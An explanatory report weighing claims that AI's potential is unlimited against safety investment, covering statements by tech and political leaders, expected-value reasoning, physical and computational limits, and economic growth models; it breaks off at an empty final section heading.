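# Whether AI's Potential Is Unlimited, and How to Weigh Its Promised Benefits Against Safety Investment

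## What people mean when they call AI's potential unlimited

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. Company leaders, investors and politicians often call its potential unlimited. Some of them conclude that governments should require little of the companies that build it, because every rule or test delays the benefits. Other people think the possible harm is just as unlimited and conclude that development should stop. How much safety a society should demand of AI depends partly on physics and economics, and partly on what people mean by "unlimited", which they seldom explain.

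In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The upside means the total benefit AI would bring if its development goes well. A catastrophe means an irreversible disaster that AI causes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A wave of scams or a large hack, however damaging, is not a catastrophe because people can recover from it.

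### Who makes the claim

On November 2, 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety, Elon Musk spoke in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had launched his own AI company, xAI, earlier that year. He predicted "a future of abundance" in which nobody would need a job, as Taylor reported in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (2023), and he compared AI to a magic genie. According to the transcript, Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, he said this genie doesn't limit people to three wishes: "you just have as many wishes as you want". He called that "both good and bad", having already remarked that stories about genies usually end badly. He also compared regulators to referees and said that having one is a good thing.

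In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay published on October 16, 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He also alleged a long campaign to demoralize society about technology, and listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among its names. His venture capital firm, a16z, invests in technology companies, so he profits if they grow.

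Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more careful case in early October 2026, when a Politico interviewer asked how his view of AI rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic. Altman answered that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026) reports that he would refuse a bargain that ruled out every hack, scam and misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which he said people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand but not "the really catastrophic risk", a limit that most headlines left out.

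US President Donald Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were more about rivalry than abundance. In mid-September, just after several company heads called for slower development, he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI, wins" and said people who wanted guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Information Age, *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown*, 2026). On September 22 he told the United Nations that US documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He signed an order on the new name a week later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In early November he was praising the "riches" that AI brings while grassroots opposition to it grew, Porter wrote in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to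 ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026). His stake is political because he presents the American lead over China as something he means to keep.

All four men gain if the public believes them, which is a good reason to look for other evidence but little reason to conclude that they are wrong. If someone would praise a technology whether or not it deserved it, his praise is almost no evidence either way.

AI companies' commercial interests can favor warnings as well as promises. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* compares two interviews that Altman gave to the same reporter in September 2026. In one he said the next models would be "sobering for everybody"; four days later he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The outlet judged that neither statement is false and that OpenAI needs the public to believe both. The optimism is a response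 to a public that has turned against AI, while the warnings make it harder for lawmakers to act against the company. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, noted the same tension across the industry, whose leaders say the technology could be catastrophic while competing to make it more powerful. If a commercial motive were enough to refute the promises, it would also refute the warnings.

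### Four different claims

"Unlimited" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Calling AI's potential unlimited can mean that what AI can do has no physical limit. Andreessen comes close to this when he proposes to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Read literally, that is a claim about matter, heat and computation, and physicists can check it. Musk's prediction that AI "will be able to do everything" is much weaker than it sounds, because he was talking about jobs. People do a finite number of jobs, and a machine could do them all and still be subject to hard physical limits.

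A person may instead mean that economic growth has no ceiling. Andreessen describes a chain in which better tools raise productivity, productivity raises wages, wages raise demand, and demand leads to new supply, "with no upper bound". He concedes that natural resources have sharp limits and bases his case for perpetual growth on technology alone. This claim could refer to steady growth or accelerating growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years and, if it never stops, will eventually pass any level without its growth rate ever rising. Andreessen also endorses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", a far bolder forecast in which progress builds on itself so that the rate rises too. Even growth that continues forever can have a ceiling. An economy of size 100 that adds 50 in the first year, 25 in the second, and half the previous year's amount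 every year after that will never reach 200.

Calling AI's potential unlimited can also be a claim about its value to people. Andreessen borrows the economist Milton Friedman's observation that human wants are infinite, and infers that demand is infinite too. Even if he is right, endless wants do not add up to endless value if most of them matter very little. His own essay quotes Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money will buy a better Coke than the one everybody else drinks, so for that product, at least, extra wealth no longer buys extra quality. Musk raised a similar worry when he asked how people would find meaning with a genie that could do everything for them. An economy could in principle grow without end while well-being leveled off. Well-being can also rise with little economic growth, since a cheap cure may be worth a great deal to patients and add little to measured output.

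The most modest reading is that a ceiling exists but lies so far away that nobody needs to think about it. Musk gave a clear example in 2023. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, he told Sunak, meaning that they improve slowly, then steeply, and then level off, and he expected AI to stay on "the exponential portion of the S-curve for a long time". An S-curve has a top, so this is a claim about distance. It is hard to check from below. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is

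$$k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $y$ is the present level, $L$ is the ceiling and $k$ is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all, a difference that few measurements could detect.

How soon AI would reach a ceiling also depends heavily on how fast it improves. Musk said AI capability grows five- to tenfold a year. That figure is loose because capability has no agreed unit, but if it is right and the ceiling is a million times above the present level, AI would get there in six years at tenfold growth and in under nine at fivefold. An economy growing at 2% a year would need about 700 years to grow by the same factor. So people who expect very fast progress have less excuse for ignoring the ceiling than people who expect slow progress, though they tend to talk as if the reverse were true.

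Whether a distant limit matters also depends on the decision. A limit several centuries away is irrelevant to a legislature considering three months of mandatory tests, but it could matter a lot to someone adding up all the benefits AI will ever bring.

The case for developing AI quickly can rest on benefits that are enormous but finite, without calling AI's potential unlimited. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s. They write that the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years by the end of the century, and they give electrification part of the credit.

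### Expected value, safety investment and hazard

Economists usually start from expected value when they compare a large possible gain with a large possible loss. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose that a company can release a powerful system now or after a year of tests. All the numbers are invented. If things go well, a release now brings benefits worth 100 units. If they go badly, it does damage worth 500, and the chance of that is 10%. The expected value of releasing now is

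$$0.90 \times 100 - 0.10 \times 500 = 40.$$

The tests cut the chance of disaster to 4%, but the public waits a year, so the benefits shrink to 95. The expected value of testing first is

$$0.96 \times 95 - 0.04 \times 500 = 71.2.$$

Testing first comes out well ahead. Now suppose the chance of disaster is 0.5% without the tests and 0.2% with them, and everything else stays the same. Releasing now comes to 97 and testing first to about 93.8, so the company should release now. So two people who agree completely about the benefits can still disagree about the tests, because they disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much the tests would help.

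The year of tests is an example of safety investment, which covers any money, computing power, staff or time spent on making AI less likely to cause harm. Much of it never appears in a budget under that name. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its own staff (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). Keeping such a promise would mostly take employees' time, and might delay a release.

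Expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, and critics of Altman's October remarks objected on this point. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" make the decision for everyone else, and the AI skeptic Gary Marcus paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) quotes both. Andreessen had responded to this sort of complaint in 2023 by citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the other 98% goes to society. If AI follows that pattern, Marcus is wrong about who gets most of the money. But the estimate concerns how gains are divided, so it doesn't address DeSantis's objection, which is about who may impose a risk on people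 who never agreed to it.

Risks also build up over time. A useful measure of this is the hazard, which is the chance per month or year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Information Age reported. If the hazard were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year leaves a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Many people who would reject a risk of 10% a decade would find 1% a year tolerable-sounding, though the two are nearly the same risk. Altman has called a 10% chance of AI killing people by the end of this decade unacceptable, according to Sunil, and insists that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. He and Hubinger seem to disagree more about how large the risk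 is than about how much risk is tolerable.

### The argument for requiring little, and its mirror image

With these terms the policy argument is easy to write out.

1. The upside of AI is unlimited, or at least enormous.
2. Safety requirements reduce the upside or delay it.
3. The possible losses are smaller, or unlikely.

Therefore governments should require little.

Hardly anyone makes the whole argument. Andreessen asserts the enormous upside and the harm of delay outright, and he treats talk of extreme losses as a symptom of pessimism. Trump is confident that the losses will not happen, and he objects to rules for a different reason, arguing that restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Altman accepts the argument when the risk is hacks, scams or other misuse, but not when it is catastrophe, so quoting him in support of light rules across the board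 leaves out half of his view. In their June essay, he and Pachocki even ask for an international organization that could slow the most advanced development when necessary.

Some requirements reduce AI's potential benefits, but it is doubtful that others do. Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT in Australia, told Information Age that slower development could hold back good uses of AI, which is surely right but incomplete. Altman and Pachocki point out that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws, driver's licenses and crash tests. Such rules may have increased the benefits of cars by letting people use them with less fear.

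Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the size of the whole upside is not the amount that a rule would take away. In the invented example, testing takes away 5 units out of 100. A regulator should weigh those 5 units, not the full 100, against the reduction in risk that testing brings. The first premise is also in tension with the third, because a catastrophe would wipe out the upside along with everything else. The more AI could bring, the more a catastrophe would destroy. Someone who believes in an enormous upside therefore cannot easily say that the possible losses are small, and has to argue, with evidence, that they are unlikely.

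The opposite argument has the same structure: the possible loss is unlimited because extinction is permanent, restrictions make it less likely, and the benefits people give up are smaller or will arrive later anyway, so any restriction is justified. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to this argument in September 2026, when he said that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes and asked Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The image is persuasive because a driver loses almost nothing by braking. A pause in AI would mean losing benefits, including help curing any illnesses the technology would otherwise have helped to cure in the meantime.

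Andreessen wants people to count this loss, and he has a point. He attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should restrict activities that might do serious harm, even before anyone has proved the harm. He says it would have blocked almost all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its use against civilian nuclear power was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Even if that history is doubtful, restrictions do hurt some people, and they can also create dangers. Altman says that severe limits on access could go "horribly wrong" by shutting people out of power over their own future. His extreme example is a single San Francisco laboratory that keeps the technology and hands out the benefits. Almost nobody proposes that. In a reply reported by Stanciuc, an Anthropic spokesperson said the rules the company wants would apply only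 to frontier models, the most advanced systems.

Neither argument works if "unlimited" literally means infinite. If the gain in the example is infinite instead of 100 units, a 90% chance and a 96% chance of it both have infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer releasing now over testing first, or the reverse. If the loss is also infinite, the sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. To get a recommendation from either argument, a person has to assign finite values to both the gain and the loss.

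## Physical and computational limits

AI has physical limits. It runs on computers, which use energy, store information in matter and give off heat, and physicists have worked out hard limits on all of these. It is more useful to ask whether any of the limits are close enough to matter.

### The least energy and the highest speed

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. If a computer resets a bit to 0 and keeps no record of the old value, that information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum cost per bit is

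$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second at a precision common in AI work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is some 550 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But one arithmetic operation erases many bits, so its minimum is higher. If it erases a thousand (a rough guess), the energy used is still about 550,000 times the minimum.

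To reach Landauer's limit, ordinary chips need about 19 doublings in computing per watt, a factor of 550,000. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. These trends imply that computing per watt doubles roughly every 23 months. At that pace, ordinary chips would reach the limit in a little under 40 years.

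Landauer's limit, however, applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores the old value. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps. A reversible computer could therefore in principle go below the limit, although correcting its errors would still mean erasing bits.

A second limit applies to speed, and reversible steps do not get around it. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd started from the quantum mechanical result that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to move to a fully distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second. By $E = mc^2$, a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most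 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd also calculated that a kilogram of matter in a one-liter volume could store about 10³¹ bits.

If an H100 with its mounting weighs about a kilogram, and each of its arithmetic operations counts as a thousand elementary ones, it falls short of Lloyd's bound by a factor of about 5 × 10³². Closing that gap would take more than two centuries even if speed doubled every two years. Lloyd warned that engineers may never reach the bound, because almost all the energy in a real computer is locked up in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to all the matter there is, and the total is still finite.

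### How soon growth would reach the limits

Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 19 terawatts (trillion watts). If energy use rises in step with economic output, and output grows at a constant rate $g$, the number of years until energy use reaches some limit is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{limit}/\text{present use})}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

| Energy use equals | Growth of 2.3% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
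|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight striking Earth (1,740 terawatts) | about 200 years | about 17 years |
| All the sunlight striking Earth (174,000 terawatts) | about 400 years | about 35 years |
| The Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts) | about 1,300 years | about 117 years |

Energy use that grows 2.3% a year increases almost tenfold each century. If it grew 30% a year, it could match all the sunlight that reaches Earth within the lifetime of a child born today. Explosive economic growth would therefore run into physical limits in that time unless the economy could grow without using more energy.

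The limit in the first row probably matters most for people on Earth. Nuclear fusion could supply energy without sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Extra heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight would warm Earth almost as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Moving into space would extend growth for a surprisingly short time. If an economy used the Sun's whole output and its energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would need the output of 100 billion such stars about 1,100 years later. The Milky Way has roughly that many stars, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space an economy can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that.

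### Growth without more energy

However, output can grow without a matching rise in energy use. A better medicine, for example, may take no more energy to make than a worse one. According to a short-term projection in the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an AI-driven boost to growth would raise global energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%, because most of the growth would come in rich countries and in knowledge-based services.

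The energy needed for a given AI task has also recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. But AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. People ran more tasks, and newer uses such as video generation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. So far AI has not grown without using more energy, even if it helps other industries do so.

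Hardware cannot deliver tenfold yearly gains in energy efficiency for long either. At that rate, the 550,000-fold gap between an H100 and Landauer's minimum would close in six years. After that, ordinary chips could do more per joule only if programmers found ways to do the same task with fewer operations.

For output to grow 2.3% a year for 400 years on constant energy, each unit of output would have to use about 9,000 times less energy than it does now. The energy needed for food, heating and steel cannot fall that far, because growing a crop or melting ore takes a minimum amount. Nearly all growth would have to come from things like better designs, treatments or entertainment, whose value has little to do with the energy that goes into them. No law of physics rules that out, so energy limits prevent endless growth in physical production but not necessarily in economic value, which depends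 on what people would go on wanting.

### Problems that more computing power does not solve

Some limits would remain even if energy were free. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. D would take a program's code and use H to predict whether that program stops when it reads its own code. If the prediction is that it stops, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D runs on its own code, H's prediction about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

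Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. A later theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs do, so no test can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if its developers designed it to be easy to check. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also consistent with this limit, because each settles a particular question.

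Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination of 200 yes-or-no choices. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical maximum and checking one combination per operation, would need about 94 years. With 300 choices, it would need about 10³² years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of practical problems, including many in scheduling and routing, has no method that avoids this kind of rapid growth in computing time in every case.

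Intractability rules out a practical method that perfectly solves every problem of a certain kind, but few people need one. Real problems often have structure that a clever method can use, which is how mathematicians in 2006 found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, a problem far too large for brute force. A delivery company also benefits from a very good route, even if it isn't the shortest.

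The limits on predicting chaotic systems are harder to overcome, because small errors grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. The real gain is smaller because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. AI can make forecasts cheaper and better within that period, but it cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. There is little reason to expect it to do much better with wars or financial crashes, which also depend on small accidents.

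Experiments take time as well. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years lasts at least five years, however quickly a computer designed the drug. AI could help researchers choose better drugs to test, or find an early change in the blood that predicts survival. But researchers would first have to confirm that the change predicts survival, which also takes years.

### Whether general intelligence can be unlimited

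Some critics argue that the idea of unlimited general intelligence is a fallacy. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence is always specialized for particular kinds of problem, so the idea of a mind that is good at everything makes no sense. Mathematical support comes from the "no free lunch" theorems for search methods, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. All search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

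The no-free-lunch theorems seem to be a sound argument against literally unlimited generality, as does undecidability, but they are a weak argument against AI that greatly exceeds people. The theorems average over every possible problem, and the vast majority of those are random noise with no pattern to find, which nobody needs to solve. The problems people care about come from one world with stable regularities. One method can be much better than another at those problems while being worse at noise, just as people outperform chimpanzees at engineering without being good at everything.

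An AI doesn't need unlimited generality to outperform people at most of their work. It could have the same specialties as people but work faster, remember more, and run as many copies at once. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the New Carlisle data center has enough power for 55 million brains. Computers are much less energy-efficient than brains, at least for some tasks, but nothing in physics suggests that human intelligence is near the maximum.

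### The limits that bind now

The limits that slow AI today are much more ordinary, such as electricity. The IEA projected that data centers' electricity use would roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November outlook puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centers' demand grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole.

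Delivering power is often harder than generating it. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centers. Better equipment and more flexible rules could let grids take up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term, so part of this limit depends on policy. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck, and cites 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

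Some developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA found that this requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025.

Chips are also in short supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers also have limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA's Natalie Kauf (2026) put both on a timeline of bottlenecks marked at two, four and six years, along with turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Financing may also become a constraint. An Epoch AI case study found that it is unlikely to be the immediate one, but the IEA notes that technology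 companies can no longer pay for the expansion from their own balance sheets.

Despite all this, growth is still fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The slowdown is weak evidence of a ceiling because 2023 was an exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. The power record for a single site has since risen slightly faster.

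That growth in power use has to slow within a decade, long before computing reaches Landauer's limit. A 1.1-gigawatt site that doubled every ten months would draw about 4,500 gigawatts after ten years. The IEA's projection implies that the whole world will use about 3,600 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2030.

A legislature writing rules for the next five or ten years can ignore Landauer's limit, Lloyd's bound and the output of the Sun. Until about 2030, power grids, memory and chip packaging will limit the pace of AI more than these will, and slow experiments will delay some benefits well beyond that. These delays will happen with or without safety rules, so a rule sets back the benefits only by the delay it adds. If a company can test a model while it waits for the power to run it widely, the test may add little delay, whereas three months of tests on a model that is ready for release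 could delay it by the full three months. Shortages of chips and power do not make AI safe in the meantime, since better software can get more capability from the chips that companies already own.

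## How much economic growth AI could produce

The laws of physics allow far more economic growth than any country has ever had. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for more than a century. Economists who study AI usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year or more, which would double the economy in under three years. Whether AI could make the economy grow close to that fast depends on how much the work AI can't do slows the rest of the economy, and on how much AI can speed up research and investment.

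### Bottlenecks

Economists often treat production as a long list of tasks. A hospital needs diagnoses and a working boiler, and a surplus of diagnoses does little to make up for a broken boiler. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, scarce tasks hold back the total. A standard formula for output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

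where $x_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. Suppose workers start by doing one unit of every task, so that output is 1. AI then makes a share $a$ of the tasks infinitely productive. Because σ is below one, the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so an infinite $x_i$ adds nothing to the integral. Only the other $1-a$ tasks still count. If the displaced workers stay put, where their work no longer adds anything, output becomes

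$$Y = (1-a)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets $1/(1-a)$ units of labor, and output rises by that factor again:

$$Y = (1-a)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \times \frac{1}{1-a} = (1-a)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

With σ = 0.5 and half the tasks infinitely productive, output doubles if workers stay in their current tasks and quadruples if they move to the other half. Each pair in the table shows how many times larger output becomes, first if workers stay and then if they move.

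| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 5 / 10 |
| 90% | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 220 / 2,200 |
| 99% | 7.2 / 720 | 100 / 10,000 | 46,000 / 4,600,000 |

Every number in the table is finite. As long as people have to do even 1% of the tasks, AI can add only a limited amount, and growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that 1%. Unlimited growth therefore requires machines to do every essential task. A one-time gain can still be enormous. A hundredfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of 26% a year.

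The size of the gain depends heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They calculate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if the workers and machines in other tasks stayed fixed. If all the displaced workers moved into those other tasks, the gain would be about 78%, though a laid-off accountant may need years to become an electrician. Software is 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would add only about 2% to output, even at σ = 0.5.

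Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Like Jones and Tonetti, they rely on studies of how easily machines replace labor, whereas σ measures how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti argue that such studies give an upper bound on σ. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI does most of the work.

Experience with computers suggests that σ is below one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. If computing could easily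 replace other inputs, its share would have risen as it got cheaper, because businesses would have bought much more of it.

### How growth could accelerate

The bottleneck formula describes a single jump in productivity. It leaves out the possibility that AI does research and builds more of its own inputs, which could make growth faster every year.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, begins with an economy in which machines do every task needed to produce goods. Output is then $Y = AK$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and $A$ is the level of technology. If the economy reinvests a share $s$ of its output and technology improves at rate $g$, output grows at $g + sA$ a year, ignoring wear and tear. Each improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate. The rate has no ceiling, but it is finite on any given date.

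If machines also do all the research, the acceleration can be much sharper. A simplified version of the equation for technology is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varphi}$$

where $c$ is the initial growth rate and φ measures whether progress makes further progress easier. If $A$ starts at 1 and φ is above zero, $A$ becomes infinite after $1/(\varphi c)$ years. With $c$ at 2% and φ at 0.5, that takes 100 years. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the date only shows that the model must have stopped applying by then.

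If φ is negative, growth slows down even if machines do everything. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find, which is some evidence that φ is negative. AI could absorb far more existing knowledge than any human researcher, which might help, but it could not make discoveries that aren't there to be made.

Whether growth explodes also depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Aghion and colleagues find that machines must do every task for growth to explode when σ is below one, but that automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough when σ is exactly one. They also point out that an AI could improve itself very quickly without the economy growing very quickly. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. If output needs both, the slow improvement in power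 plants limits its growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the fuller case that explosive growth is plausible, based partly on returns to scale. If AI can do all human work, an economy can increase its whole workforce by investing, just as it now increases its stock of machines. Doubling every physical input should roughly double output, since the economy could build a second copy of everything. More research would raise output further, because everyone can use the same idea at once. They use an earlier estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth therefore accelerates if 1% more physical inputs raise output by more than 0.68%. This condition is easy to meet unless land, energy or something else that investment cannot expand becomes scarce.

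They also estimate what a digital worker would cost. If the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running an equally efficient AI would have cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 hardware prices. An economy that saved 20% of its income could then add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year, without any new technology. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which digital workers would need for physical jobs such as plumbing.

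Their argument depends on AI that can flexibly replace people across almost the whole economy. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They also consider what would happen if developers cannot make AI reliable enough to work unsupervised. If people therefore had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks, and σ were one-third, the bottleneck formula would give an eightfold gain. Spread over several decades, that would fall well short of explosive growth. Safety investment that makes AI more reliable could therefore increase the economic gains.

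*GATE* (2025) describes a simulation built by Epoch AI in which users can test such assumptions. The simulation centers on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and lets more copies of it run. That raises output, some of which pays for more computing. Users can choose between the two cases in the bottleneck formula, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force for good. They can also add limits such as scarce land and energy.

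Epoch AI's most important assumption is that enough effective compute will automate one task after another. It leaves out shortages of training data and the possibility that new tasks appear. It also assumes that a single well-meaning planner makes all the investment decisions. Real investors compete with each other and may be unable to capture the full benefit of their research, though an optional setting accounts for the uncaptured benefit.

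### How weak links delay an explosion

Jones and Tonetti combine the two mechanisms in one model, where automation produces ideas, ideas produce more automation, and the tasks people still do act as weak links. They estimate that US productivity growth since 1950 would have been at least 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any new tasks. The tasks left to people would have limited the gains from better machines.

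They then run two versions of the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Weak links delay this explosion, since a simple explosive equation with the same starting growth rate would reach infinity in a little over 20 years.

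Their numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over, a step they call "heroic". When they assume half that rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Even the fast version may underestimate growth, because computers improved quickly while people ran the research, and AI that does the research itself could speed up progress further. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones scenario it discusses, mainly because it expects earlier automation.

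Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring the risks forward. Faster growth requires machines to strengthen nearly every link, but someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. If Jones is right, society could face serious dangers from AI long before it receives most of the benefits.

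### Signs of an approaching explosion

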